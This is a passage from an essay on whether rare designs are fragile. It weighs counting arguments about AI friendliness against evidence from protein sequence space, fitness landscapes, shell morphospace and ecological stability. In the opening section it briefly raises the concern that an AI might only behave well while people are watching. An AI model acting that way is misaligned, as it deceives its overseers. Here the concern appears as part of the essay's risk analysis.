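This is probably true of settings chosen blindly. Critics reply that it is itself a counting argument, about measures, and fails for the same reason. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most might produce little more than blobs of brain tissue. Yet legs are common among real animals of that intelligence, because they are useful for moving about on land and animals inherit them from ancestors that had them. A measure that made legs common would also need very specific information, and evolution on Earth supplied it.

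Like MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of aircraft, the example of legs shows only that a rare property can be what a particular process usually produces. The critic who offers it doesn't claim that friendliness will turn out to be like legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a selection process that reliably produces AI systems that don't kill people.

The defender's own example, whose numbers are purely illustrative, supports a similar point. He gives a random superintelligent network odds of 1 to 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ of being friendly. He then estimates that learning from human text raises the chance to about 20 per cent, and that further training raises it to about 50 per cent. The count of possibilities gives him the starting odds, but his final figure depends on his estimates of the effects of training.

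Picking out a target with a share of 1 in 2ᵏ takes *k* bits of information, so Dawkins's bicycle lock takes 12. Even a share of 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ takes only about 33,000 bits, or roughly 4 kilobytes, which would fit on two pages of plain text. Developers train large language models on trillions of words. That is more than enough information in total, but much of it may be irrelevant to the target, and all of it together may fail to distinguish an AI with good goals from one that merely behaves well while people are watching.

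So if viable designs are a small share of the possibilities, that is a reason to ask what selects among them, but the share is not itself a probability of failure. Belrose and Pope's title goes too far if "no evidence" means that rarity is irrelevant, because a blind process would miss a tiny target. Someone who expects a good outcome has to say what would steer events towards it, and someone who expects a bad one has to show that nothing will, or that the selection favours something else.

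## How rare working designs are in biology

Biochemists can make and test huge numbers of different proteins, so for proteins, unlike civilisations or goals, people have tried to measure what share work. The results range from about one sequence in six to one in 10⁷⁷, mostly because researchers counted different things as working and tried different sequences.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a compact shape. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20⁸⁰ possible chains of 80, or about 10¹⁰⁴. Laboratories can test only a tiny part of these, so every estimate of the working fraction extrapolates from a sample.

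### Six trillion random proteins

In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) made about 6 × 10¹² proteins, each with 80 random amino acids, and looked for any that would bind ATP, which supplies energy for much of what cells do. They joined each protein to the messenger RNA that encoded it, then washed the mixture over a column with ATP attached. The proteins that stuck to the column were still attached to their RNA, so the researchers could copy that RNA and repeat the process.

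*Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) reports that 6.2 per cent of the proteins bound to the column after eight rounds. The search produced four new ATP-binding proteins, apparently unrelated to one another or to any known natural protein. After further mutation and selection, 34 per cent of the library bound. The best protein, 18-19, bound ATP at least a thousand times more tightly than it bound other nucleotides.

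Keefe and Szostak estimated that about 1 in 10¹¹ random sequences of this length would work. Four successes in 6 × 10¹² sequences is only 1 in 1.5 × 10¹², but a higher estimate is reasonable if the repeated washing and copying lost most of the proteins that could have bound. Brem describes the estimate as the share with "any given biological activity", which goes well beyond the experiment because it tested only one activity.

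The standard for counting a protein as working was also low. Brem points out that the proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have bound with help from their attached RNA, so some might have failed without it. According to *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*, protein 18-19 needs a high concentration of the molecule it binds to stay folded, unlike many natural proteins.

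Other searches for simple binding have succeeded. In *The use of mRNA display to select high-affinity protein-binding peptides*, Wilson, Keefe and Szostak (2001) started with about 10¹³ random peptides, or short chains of amino acids, and found 20 that bound a protein called streptavidin. This may be partly because streptavidin is easy to bind. A review, *De Novo Genes*, notes that peptides containing one particular run of three amino acids bind it especially well, and a given run of three appears at a given position in one random chain in 8,000.

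Functional RNA sequences are similarly rare. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* estimates that about 1 in 10¹² or 10¹³ random RNA sequences can carry out certain chemical reactions. Szostak concluded from his own experiment that "getting function from randomness is hard," as quoted in ASBMB's *Close to a miracle*.

### Estimates that start from natural enzymes

Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, usually have to do more than bind to a molecule. In *Searching sequence space for protein catalysts*, Taylor, Walter and colleagues (2001) studied chorismate mutase, an enzyme that bacteria need to make some of their amino acids. They replaced all of its helices with random ones built from eight kinds of amino acid, four that attract water and four that repel it, but kept the natural pattern in which the water-repelling ones face the inside of the protein. Using selection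 in living bacteria, they found some versions that still worked.

Allowing only four amino acids at each position instead of 20 removes four-fifths of the options there. Over 60 positions, that leaves about 1 in 10⁴² of the possible sequences. The success rate within such a library is therefore very different from the share of all sequences that work. Based on experiments on this enzyme, biologists have suggested that about 1 in 10²³ sequences has its structure and function, but the true share could be far smaller if that figure covers only sequences with the right pattern.

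The 1 in 10⁷⁷ figure comes from a 2004 experiment on beta-lactamase, an enzyme that lets bacteria destroy penicillin. It started with a version of the enzyme that barely worked. Each of four trials replaced a cluster of ten amino acids with random ones that kept the natural pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling positions, then tested whether any function remained. The results implied that about 1 in 10⁶⁴ sequences with the right pattern would form a working domain, a part of a protein that folds as a unit. The 2004 paper then adjusted for how rare suitable patterns are and how many folds might do a given job, and concluded that the share of all sequences with a specific function "may be as low as" 1 in 10⁷⁷.

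This is the *p*ⁿ formula again, with clusters as the conditions. If a domain has 15 clusters, a share of 1 in 10⁶⁴ means each cluster works about once in 18,000 tries. If the true rate per cluster were ten times higher, the share for the domain would be 1 in 10⁴⁹. Starting from an enzyme that barely works probably makes the estimated share too low, because a sturdier enzyme could tolerate more changes.

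Miller (2025), in *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins*, suggests that researchers may make the opposite error and overestimate how many sequences work, because they mostly sample sequences close to a natural protein, which tolerate changes better than distant ones do. The paper estimates rarity in a new way, from how quickly proteins stop working as mutations accumulate, and concludes that functional sequences are often exceedingly rare. Miller belongs to the Biologic Institute, an intelligent-design research group, and opponents of evolution often cite estimates of this kind.

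For proteins in which mutations tend to worsen one another's effects, Miller writes the chance of still working after *n* changes as e^(−α*n* − β*n*²), where α is the initial rate of loss and β describes how fast that rate increases. If α is 0.1 and β is 0, the chance of working is 61 per cent after five changes and 0.7 per cent after 50. If β is instead 0.01, the chance is 47 per cent after five changes but only about 1 in 10¹³ after 50. The two chances differ modestly after five changes, but by a factor of about 70 billion after 50. Miller acknowledges that nobody has determined, for any protein, how β changes far from the natural sequence.

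For these proteins, Miller also counts only sequences within a set distance of the natural one. Under his tighter limit, up to about 57 per cent of the amino acids can differ. For a protein of 150 amino acids, only about 1 in 10⁴³ of all sequences is that close, so his method can't give a higher share of working sequences even if every one of those works. He treats the share further out as effectively zero because no blind search could find a working sequence there. But nearly all sequences are further out. If just 1 in 10⁴¹ of those worked, far too few to find blindly, they would still outnumber all the sequences inside the limit by 100 to 1. His method is better suited to counting variants of one protein than to counting every sequence that could do its job.

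### Random genes in living bacteria

Experiments that put random genes into bacteria give much higher figures. In 2017 Neme and colleagues reported that some random peptides help *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, grow. Each cell carried a random gene on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and the researchers tracked which genes became more common as the cells multiplied.

Castro and Tautz (2021), in *The Effects of Sequence Length and Composition of Random Sequence Peptides*, tracked such cells through four rounds of regrowth. Across nine experiments, about 16 per cent of clones (cells with the same random gene) became more common and 36 per cent less common. Peptides of 8 to 20 amino acids were more likely to do well than longer ones.

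A clone can become more common without its peptide being useful. If 100 clones start out equally common and 36 of them grow to only a quarter of the size of the others, each of the other 64 rises from 1 per cent of the culture to about 1.4 per cent just by growing normally. Cells also spend resources on carrying the plasmid, so a random gene that reduced this burden would spread even if its peptide did nothing. *A novel type of colistin resistance genes selected from random sequence space* argues that this burden most likely explains the earlier report of growth benefits, and *De Novo Genes* also warns that the report may have overestimated the share of helpful peptides.

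Bhave and Tautz (2021), in *Effects of the Expression of Random Sequence Clones on Growth*, retested individual clones. Harmful ones stopped growing because they set off a general stress response. The clones that had done well didn't grow faster in the exponential phase, but they did outcompete a neutral clone. Those clones therefore had a real advantage, but this test alone can't show whether it came from a useful peptide or from a plasmid that burdened the cell less.

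Some experiments use a stricter test, in which a cell has to overcome a specific threat. The colistin paper describes random genes that protect bacteria from an antibiotic. *Selection of a de novo gene that can promote survival* describes a search through about 10⁸ random genes, encoding 28 amino acids on average, for ones that counteract a toxin. This library was tiny compared with Keefe and Szostak's, but it produced a gene that helps cells survive. One reason may be that a peptide can help by disrupting something the cell already does, which, according to the colistin paper, is easier than performing a new function.

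### Folding as the standard

Many proteins have to fold before they can work, so the share of chains that fold is another measure of rarity. In *The Emergence of Novel Versus Known Three-Dimensional Structures from Random Sequences*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used software to predict which random chains would fold. The American Peptide Society's *Protein Space Illuminated* (2026) gives their results for chains of about 120 amino acids. Only about 1 in 10⁹ fully random chains were predicted to fold, compared with 17.2 per cent of chains that repeated a random stretch of ten amino acids. The 1 in 10⁹ figure must be an extrapolation, since the team tested only about a million chains of each kind.

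There are about 10¹⁵⁶ possible chains of 120 amino acids, but only 10¹³ consist of a ten-amino-acid stretch repeated 12 times. A random draw from the whole space would almost never land in this rich region. Evolution can reach it much more easily, because cells sometimes duplicate short pieces of DNA.

The 17 per cent figure depends on how reliable the software is. Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, found that AlphaFold 2 often made confident but implausible predictions of coiled structures called beta-solenoids for repeated random sequences. Beta-solenoids were also the most common structures in Yang and colleagues' results for short repeats. Yang and colleagues used a different program and rechecked representative structures with AlphaFold 3. They also made in the laboratory a rare helical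 structure from their survey, and it closely matched the prediction, which is good evidence for that structure but not for the overall percentage.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The table compares the main estimates. The last column gives the expected number of successes in 10³⁸ blind draws, the number Miller estimates as the maximum of distinct gene variants that could have existed in Earth's history.

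| Standard of working | Sequences sampled | Estimated share | Successes in 10³⁸ draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone becomes more common in a culture (Castro and Tautz) | Random peptides in bacteria | 16% | 10³⁷ |
| Software predicts a fold (Yang and colleagues) | Random chains of about 120 | 1 in 10⁹ | 10²⁹ |
| Binds ATP (Keefe and Szostak) | Random chains of 80 | 1 in 10¹¹ | 10²⁷ |
| Has the structure and function of chorismate mutase | Altered versions of the enzyme | 1 in 10²³ | 10¹⁵ |
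| Performs a specific function with any domain-sized fold | Altered versions of beta-lactamase | 1 in 10⁷⁷ | 10⁻³⁹ |

Much of the difference comes from the function the protein has to perform. A protein that binds ATP only needs a suitable surface, while an enzyme may have to hold several chemical groups in exact positions and change shape at the right moment. Miller raises this objection to the random-library experiments, and it is fair, because nobody has shown that complex enzymes are as common as ATP binders.

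The share of sequences that work also depends on whether every structure that can do the job counts. Keefe and Szostak accepted every protein that bound ATP, whatever its shape, whereas the 1 in 10²³ figure covers only one structure. If 10,000 unrelated structures can do a job and each is equally common, the share of sequences that can do it is 10,000 times the share for any one of them. The 2004 estimate includes an attempt to allow for other folds, but it is based on measurements of only one.

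The two kinds of experiment would give different answers even if everyone agreed on the standard. A random library of 10¹³ sequences will almost certainly miss anything much rarer than 1 in 10¹³, so the successes researchers report from such libraries are bound to be fairly common. Work on altered natural enzymes can produce much smaller estimates, but only by extrapolating far beyond the sequences tested.

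Even for one protein and one test, the result can depend on which sequences are sampled. *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains* describes two libraries of partly random versions of a small natural protein module. One used only amino acids whose three-letter genetic codes start with A or G, and the other only those whose codes start with C or U. The share of sequences that could bind the target rose after three rounds of selection in the first library, but hadn't risen even after five in the second.

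### A tiny share of an immense space

If 1 in 10¹¹ chains of 80 amino acids can bind ATP, about 10⁹³ of them can. That is ten trillion times the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). On the most pessimistic estimate, only 1 in 10⁷⁷ chains of 150 amino acids works, but there are about 10¹⁹⁵ such chains, so about 10¹¹⁸ of them would work.

These large totals don't help a blind search, because its chance of success on each try depends only on the share of sequences that work. With 10³⁸ tries, a blind search would easily find ATP binders, but it would have practically no chance of finding an enzyme if only 1 in 10⁷⁷ sequences worked. The totals matter more when a search has some information to guide it. *An evolution-based model for designing chorismate mutase enzymes* (2020) describes a statistical model trained on natural versions of the enzyme and used to design new ones.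 Many of the designs differed substantially from natural sequences yet worked like natural enzymes, and the researchers call the space of working sequences open to such models "enormous".

Evolution starts from proteins that already work, so it doesn't search blindly. How much that helps depends on whether small changes can turn one working sequence into another.

### Unused folds and missing shells

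Nature hasn't used most of the available designs. For protein folds, Sahakyan and Koonin (2026) argue in *Evolutionary constraints on protein fold diversity* that most of the unused ones would work. A fold is the overall arrangement of a protein's helices and strands, whatever its exact sequence. Biologists have described slightly more than 1,000 folds, and a search through more than 200 million predicted structures found fewer than 10,000.

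Researchers have since designed folds that nobody has seen in nature. One group made eight that combined helices with a flat sheet of four strands, and experiments confirmed that they were stable. These designs succeeded in the laboratory as often as designs based on known folds. The group estimated that more than 10,000 other new folds of this kind exist with sheets of five to eight strands.

Sahakyan and Koonin also describe simulations that began with random sequences and selected for better folding. About half of the resulting proteins matched no known structure. These took an average of 389 mutations to evolve, compared with 407 for familiar folds, and were just as stable, so the unused folds don't seem to be worse or harder to reach. Sahakyan and Koonin conclude that evolution usually gets further by adapting an existing fold than by starting again. They caution that prediction software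 makes mistakes and that there is no agreed test for whether a fold is new.

New folds do appear when there is strong pressure for novelty. Many viruses that infect bacteria make proteins that disable the bacteria's CRISPR defences. In a study of 102 families of these proteins, 75 matched no known structure. Assuming that the known folds were the only workable ones would have led biologists to greatly underestimate the number of viable designs.

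Biologists have asked the same question about whole bodies. In the 1960s the palaeontologist David Raup used an analogue computer and an oscilloscope to draw coiled shells. *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form* lists the four quantities he varied: the shape of the opening, how fast it grows, how much successive coils overlap, and where each coil lies relative to the central axis. He assumed these were independent, so every combination gave a "geometrically possible" shell.

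According to *Deep questions about the nature of early-life signals*, bivalves such as clams, gastropods such as snails, and cephalopods such as squid occupy distinct regions of this space, and much of the rest is empty. Most later researchers have built their spaces from measurements of real specimens, according to *Extinction and morphospace occupation*. Spaces like Raup's, which start from geometry, are better for finding forms that don't exist.

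George McGhee, who developed this approach further, distinguished forms that can't function from forms that a lineage can't develop or hasn't reached. Some gaps in Raup's space have an obvious mechanical cause. A clam, for example, has to open and close its two valves, and tightly overlapping coils would get in the way. The same region of the space can therefore be unworkable for clams but full of living snail species.

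A form that works can also be missing because better forms outcompete it. *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells* applies this idea to ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid with coiled shells. If one shell lets the animal swim faster than another but needs more material, both may survive in different conditions. A shell that makes the animal slower than either and needs more material than both will probably disappear, even though an animal could live in it. Forms missing for this reason would count as failures if a working design has to outcompete others, but not if it only has to keep the animal alive.

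The fraction of the space that is empty also depends on how the space is drawn, as with Bertrand's chords. Suppose one axis shows how much a shell widens with each turn, from 1 to 10,000 times, and every known shell in some group widens less than tenfold. Those shells take up 0.09 per cent of the axis on an ordinary scale, but 25 per cent on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase has the same length. Adding axes also changes the share, and *Morphological disparity across the K-Pg boundary in mollusk shells* uses a model with six quantities where Raup had four. Researchers can't tell from the percentage of empty space whether a particular missing shell would work, but they can find out by studying its mechanics.

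## Whether working designs are isolated or connected

In 1969 the biologist Frank Salisbury calculated that possible proteins vastly outnumber the proteins that could ever have existed on Earth. He concluded that mutation would almost never produce a working one, so natural selection would have nothing to act on. Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, replied that evolution only has to get from one working protein to the next, no matter how few of the possible sequences work.

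He compared this to a game in which players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every step has to be a real word. WORD can become GENE by way of WORE, GORE and GONE. Words stand for proteins and letters for amino acids. Every intermediate protein has to work because selection would usually remove a broken one before a second mutation could repair it.

Maynard Smith argued that working proteins form a network that evolution can cross if each has, on average, more than one neighbour (a protein that differs from it by one amino acid) that is at least as good in some environment. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, since each amino acid could be replaced by any of 19 others, but a single change in the DNA can produce only about 1,000 of them. Slightly more than 1 in 1,000 of those would have to be at least as good as the original.

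Maynard Smith's *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962), an earlier version of the argument, defined *f* as the share of all possible sequences that work. By that definition, proteins of 50 amino acids would form a network only if more than about 1 in 500 of them worked. The later definition applies only to neighbours, which he thought were almost certainly more likely to work than random sequences, just as changing one letter of a word is more likely to produce another word than changing every letter.

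The proteins in Keefe and Szostak's experiment had 80 amino acids, so each had 1,520 neighbours. If the 1 in 10¹¹ that bind ATP were scattered at random, only about one in 66 million of them would have a working neighbour. To meet Maynard Smith's condition, neighbours of working proteins would have to work about 66 million times as often as random sequences do.

Even when most working proteins are connected, evolution may be unable to reach some of them. An editor's note to the 1962 essay gives a formula for the unreachable share *p*, *p* = e^((*p* − 1)*fN*), where *fN* is the average number of working neighbours per protein. The share is about 20 per cent with two neighbours, 6 per cent with three, and less than 1 in 20,000 with ten. Maynard Smith compared such proteins to the wheel and the magnet, which would be useful to animals but seem impossible for evolution to produce. He hoped people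 might one day make some of these proteins artificially, so that farm animals could digest nylon and polythene.

That formula assumes that working designs are scattered at random. Where they cluster, an average of more than one working neighbour no longer guarantees a network. One of Maynard Smith's own islands consists of ALLY, ABLY, ABLE and AXLE, which average 1.5 neighbours each but connect to no other words. *A percolation theory analysis of continuous functional paths in protein sequence space* gives a similar example, a small grid where 30 per cent of the squares work. Each square has up to four neighbours, of which about 1.2 work, yet no path goes far. Proteins have hundreds of neighbours, so their paths are much less likely to reach dead ends, but a high average doesn't by itself show that working proteins are connected, so that has to be checked too.

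Maynard Smith also set aside the origin of life. His condition explains how evolution continues once a working protein exists, but the first one had to arise in some other way.

### How many neighbours work

Biologists can now estimate *f* by *deep mutational scanning*. They make thousands of variants of a gene, put them into cells, test the cells, and sequence the DNA to find out which variants did well. Sarkisyan, Bolotin and colleagues (2016), in *Local fitness landscape of the green fluorescent protein*, did this with a protein that makes a jellyfish glow. They mutated its gene at random, sorted cells by brightness, and measured 51,715 versions of the protein.

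These included 1,114 of the 1,233 versions that a single DNA change can produce. At least 75 per cent of the single changes made the protein dimmer, but most only slightly, and 9.4 per cent reduced its brightness more than fivefold. If keeping a fifth of the brightness counts as working, the natural protein has about 1,100 working neighbours. Maynard Smith's stricter standard requires a neighbour to be at least as good as the original. The researchers estimated that 23 per cent of changes were neutral, which gives about 280 neighbours that meet this standard, while his condition requires just over one.

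Nobody knows what share of all sequences glow, so this experiment can't directly compare neighbours with random sequences. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues made that comparison possible for a small part of one enzyme in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023). They chose three adjacent amino acids in dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* needs to live and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Nine DNA letters encode the three amino acids, so there are 4⁹, or 262,144, possible variants. The team edited nearly all of them into bacteria, grew the bacteria in the antibiotic, and measured how common each variant was before and after.

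Papkou and colleagues obtained results for 99.7 per cent of the variants and classified 93 per cent of those as not working. Each variant has 27 neighbours, since any one of its nine letters can change to any of three others. If the working 7 per cent were scattered at random, a working variant would have about two working neighbours. The connections they report imply an average of about 18. A working variant therefore still works after a single random change about two-thirds of the time, even though only 7 per cent of variants work overall.

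The enzyme's chemistry explains most of this. Almost all the working variants have one of two similar amino acids in the middle position, and only 4 of the 64 possible DNA triplets encode either one. Variants that meet this requirement can usually change at the other two positions and still work, just as the bicycle lock still opens when its dummy wheels are turned. The figure of 18 is also higher than it would be for changes to the protein itself, because some DNA changes leave the amino acids unchanged.

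### Drifting through a network

If many neighbouring designs are equally good, a population can move through a design space without getting better or worse. David Lipman and John Wilbur found large networks of equally good designs in a simple computer model of protein folding. Peter Schuster and colleagues later studied RNA molecules and introduced the term *neutral network* for a set of sequences that fold into the same shape and are linked by single changes.

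Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness*, tested how much these networks depend on clustering. They compared three computer models of how RNA and proteins fold or assemble with scrambled versions, in which each shape kept the same number of sequences but those sequences were placed at random. In the original models, the chance that a single change to a sequence would leave the shape intact could be many orders of magnitude higher than in the scrambled ones, and high enough for large networks to form. The models are simplified, but the comparison directly tests Maynard Smith's guess about neighbours, because only the arrangement of sequences differs between the two versions.

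A neutral network also gives a population access to new designs. Andreas Wagner's books review evidence that larger networks border on a greater variety of other shapes. A population that drifts along such a network comes within one step of designs that it could not have reached directly from its starting point. Robustness can therefore help evolution find something new. But Greenbury and colleagues point out that neighboring sequences on a network tend to border on the same other shapes, so a drifting population finds new shapes more slowly than it would if they were scattered.

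Some neutral networks are broken into pieces. RNA holds its shape partly through bonded pairs of letters, such as C with G. Turning a CG pair into a GC pair means changing both letters, and changing either one first breaks the bond. Greenbury and colleagues explain that a stem of *n* such bonds therefore splits the network into about 2ⁿ pieces, or about 32 for a stem of five. Molecules in every piece fold into the same shape, but changing one letter at a time can't take a molecule from one piece to another without breaking that shape on the way.

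Other parts of a network are connected but hard to cross. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* revisits Maynard Smith's four-letter words and finds that his path from WORD to GENE runs through the dense core of the network, where words have many neighbours. A path from OPUS to ARTS runs through words with few neighbours. Many of a population's offspring there mutate into meaningless words, so the population rarely gets across.

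### When small losses add up

A protein that tolerates most single changes may not tolerate several at once. Half the versions of the jellyfish protein with five mutations didn't glow at all. If 9.4 per cent of single changes are seriously harmful and mutations act independently, about 39 per cent of those versions should contain at least one seriously harmful change, so the remaining failures must have come from smaller losses that added up.

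Sarkisyan and colleagues attribute this mainly to a threshold in the protein's stability. Suppose a protein can lose 8 units of stability before it stops folding, and each mutation removes 2. Four mutations would have no visible effect, and the fifth would stop it folding. A model that added up the mutations' separate effects on brightness explained 70 per cent of the variation in the data, while a model with a threshold explained about 95 per cent. Testing one mutation at a time can't show how much more stability the protein can lose.

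Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024), in *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, compared random substitutions with substitutions chosen for their mild effects. They estimated that only 2 to 8 per cent of versions of a small protein module would still fold after five random substitutions, and fewer than 0.2 per cent after ten. They then used measurements of single and double substitutions to choose 34 that they expected the module to tolerate together. These can be combined in about 17 billion (2³⁴) ways. The team measured the abundance of 129,320 of the combinations in yeast cells, and 2,706 of those with more than 20 substitutions showed no detectable difference in abundance from the natural version.

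The module has only 56 amino acids, so these versions differ from the natural one at more than a third of their positions. A version could be abundant without working, so the team also tested whether altered versions could still bind their usual partner. In another set of combinations, 96 per cent of the abundant versions with nine substitutions could.

If every chosen substitution reduces a protein's stability and these losses simply add up, then a version that folds with 20 substitutions must also fold with any subset of them. It could be changed back to the natural sequence one substitution at a time, in any order, and would still fold at every step. Faure and colleagues found that a model that only adds up the effects of single substitutions accounted for 63 per cent of the variation, and allowing for interactions between pairs raised this to 72 per cent. A search guided by which substitutions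 are mild can get much further from the original protein than blind substitution, which soon leads to failure.

### Peaks that trap a population

A population can be on a connected network and still miss the best designs. The geneticist Sewall Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, worried that they might have a vast number of peaks, which are designs fitter than all their neighbours. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) quotes him as saying that selection will "easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but that innumerable others will be higher. Natural selection can't normally take a population down one peak to climb another.

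Papkou and colleagues found 514 peaks in the part of their map that contains the working variants and their neighbours. Of these, 408 were lower than the natural enzyme, while 74 gave bacteria at least 100 times as much resistance to the antibiotic as the natural enzyme does. The team simulated a million populations that started from random variants and moved one step at a time, nearly always uphill. Although those 74 high peaks were only 14 per cent of the total, 76.5 per cent of the populations ended on one, after an average of between five and six steps.

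The high peaks were easy to reach because uphill paths led to them from many variants. Half the low peaks could be reached from no more than 28 variants, whereas a typical high peak could be reached from 69 per cent of the variants on the map. The share of shortest paths that went uphill all the way fell from 86 per cent at two steps from a high peak to 21 per cent at five steps and 1 per cent at nine. But the number of paths grew so quickly with distance that at least one usually went uphill all the way.

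In *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, Li and Zhang (2025) asked whether this was typical, analysing the full map of the same enzyme and five other published landscapes. The last column of the table gives the average number of peaks if each variant's height were random. In the full enzyme map, each variant would then have about a 1 in 28 chance of being higher than all 27 of its neighbours, which gives roughly 9,300 peaks.

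| Landscape | Variants measured | Peaks | Peaks if heights were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic-resistance enzyme, full map | 261,382 | 4,055 | 9,342 |
| The part that Papkou and colleagues analysed | 135,178 | 514 | 5,913 |
| DNA signal that controls protein production in bacteria | 197,890 | 2,388 | 8,932 |
| Yeast transfer RNA | 4,176 | 85 | 313 |
| Coronavirus spike binding to its human receptor | 32,739 | 135 | 2,042 |
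| Sea anemone fluorescent protein | 8,192 | 75 | 589 |
| Antibody-binding part of a bacterial protein | 149,362 | 182 | 2,012 |

All of these landscapes are smoother than random ones, which is further evidence that neighbours resemble one another. But the chance of ending on one of the highest 14 per cent of peaks ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 per cent across the six landscapes. The bottom of that range is not much higher than the chance on random landscapes, which is about 25 per cent because more paths tend to lead to higher peaks even there. Li and Zhang conclude that the result for the resistance enzyme doesn't hold in general, and they think Papkou and colleagues overestimated how rugged their landscape was.

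Other maps also have many peaks, few of them high. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape* describes variants of a DNA site where a bacterial protein attaches to switch a gene off. One connected network contained 99.5 per cent of the variants. It had 2,092 peaks, of which only 58 worked better than the natural site. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports 2,154 to 2,453 peaks for each of three similar sites, of which 61 to 199 worked better than the natural version.

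Whether a low peak counts as a failure depends on the standard. A population can survive on a low peak for a very long time, so it succeeds if the standard is survival. If the standard is coming close to the best possible design, the same population has failed, and it can't improve by small steps. The distinction matters for the larger argument because Moorhouse and MacAskill's mostly-great future has to come close to the best possible future, which is a higher standard than survival.

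### Small maps of an immense space

All these experiments cover tiny regions. Papkou and colleagues varied three of the enzyme's roughly 160 amino acids, and they warn that choosing a different three might have produced a different landscape. Positions that depend more strongly on one another, such as those that carry out an enzyme's chemical reaction, might leave fewer paths open. Sarkisyan and colleagues sampled 90 per cent of the versions one step from the jellyfish protein, but only about 3 in 10 billion of those five steps away.

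The mutations a protein can tolerate also change as it evolves. About 10 per cent of the amino acids that stopped the jellyfish protein from glowing occur naturally at the same positions in related proteins that do glow. Other differences between the proteins must make those amino acids harmless. An evolving protein could therefore gain some routes to other working designs and lose others. Buchholz, Zeil and Pleiss (2018), in *The scale-free nature of protein sequence space*, concluded from five protein families that one or two random changes often leave a protein working, but that interactions between mutations dominate after more than ten.

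Paths between distant designs can also narrow. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* discusses a bottleneck among the intermediates between a blue and a red fluorescent protein that differ by 13 mutations. In its model, bottlenecks can appear even if the traits behind a protein's performance simply add up. But *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* reports good paths between proteins that share little of their sequence. It notes that researchers have few tools for tracing such paths, so Maynard Smith's question of whether all existing proteins belong to one network remains open.

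### What a neighbour would be for a society

The enzyme map supports the earlier distinction between rare and fragile designs. Only 7 per cent of its variants work, but a working variant still works after about two out of three small changes. A design's fragility depends on the share of variants one small change away that also work.

To apply this to a society, someone would have to define a small change. A neighbour might be the same society with one law repealed, one office abolished or one new technology in use. But repealing a parking rule and repealing the right to vote each change one law, and there is no standard unit for comparing the size of those changes. Nobody has a list of a society's neighbours like the list of a protein's 1,520 neighbours, so nobody can measure what share of them would work.

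A neighbour of a set of values might be the same set with one value missing or weighted differently. As the example with two goods suggested, the same set can be robust if its neighbours differ only in their weights, but fragile if they can also lack a value.

Countries often change their laws and seldom collapse as a result, which is reasonable evidence that most familiar small changes are tolerable. It is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar changes or many changes at once. The jellyfish protein, for example, tolerates most single mutations, but half of its variants with five mutations do not glow. A design that has withstood every small change to itself may also fail when conditions change. Some of the variants that resist trimethoprim equally well differ in how they cope with a modified form of the drug.

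Maynard Smith's condition is also far too lenient for a civilisation. Evolution can make progress if only 2 in 1,000 changes work, because a bacterial population contains more than 100 million cells, and those with harmful mutations die while the rest carry on. Humanity has only one civilisation to change. If it made changes at random and 998 out of 1,000 were fatal, the first one would almost certainly destroy it, even if a connected path of working designs led to a much better future.

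## Whether added complexity makes systems fragile

A society has far more parts than an enzyme, and many writers suspect that this alone makes it easier to break. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, showed mathematically that an ecological community could become less stable as it gained species and connections. Ecologists had assumed the opposite, expecting a forest with many species to be sturdier than one with few.

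### May's limit

May imagined a community of *S* species. Each one, left alone, would return to its usual numbers after a disturbance, at a rate he set to 1. He let each species affect any other with probability *C*, called the connectance, and drew the strength of each effect at random from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. When *S* is large, the whole community will almost certainly return to balance after a small disturbance if *s*√(*SC*) is less than 1, and almost certainly won't if it is more than 1.

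The square root appears because random effects partly cancel. With 55 species and a connectance of 0.2, about 11 others affect each species, some pushing its numbers up and some down. Their combined push grows with the square root of their number, which here is about 3.3. If *s* is 0.3, the push is 0.995, slightly less than the species' own tendency to recover, which is set at 1. Adding a 56th species raises the push above 1, though the change isn't quite that sharp in a community this small. Either halving *s* or doubling the rate at which each species recovers by itself raises the limit to 222 species. Jacquet and colleagues (2016) include that rate as a separate term in their version of the formula.

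This is a counting argument with an explicit measure. Among communities drawn by May's rule, nearly all those well above the limit are unstable. Yet rainforests and coral reefs contain hundreds or thousands of species.

### How the parts are connected

Real communities aren't assembled at random, and the pattern of their connections affects their stability. In May's own example, a community of 12 species with strong interactions and a connectance of 15 per cent has practically no chance of being stable. If the species are split into three separate groups of four, with about the same number of links overall, the chance rises to 35 per cent.

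The kind of interaction matters even more. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) calculated that random communities with a connectance of 0.1 and an *s* of 0.5 become unstable at 41 species. The threshold rises to 303 species if every interaction is between a predator and its prey, and falls to 15 if each interacting pair is equally likely to compete or to help each other. The interaction strengths can be the same in all three cases, with only their signs paired differently. Predation opposes change, because extra foxes eat more rabbits and the shortage of rabbits then reduces the number of foxes. Two species that help each other amplify change, because a rise in either raises the other.

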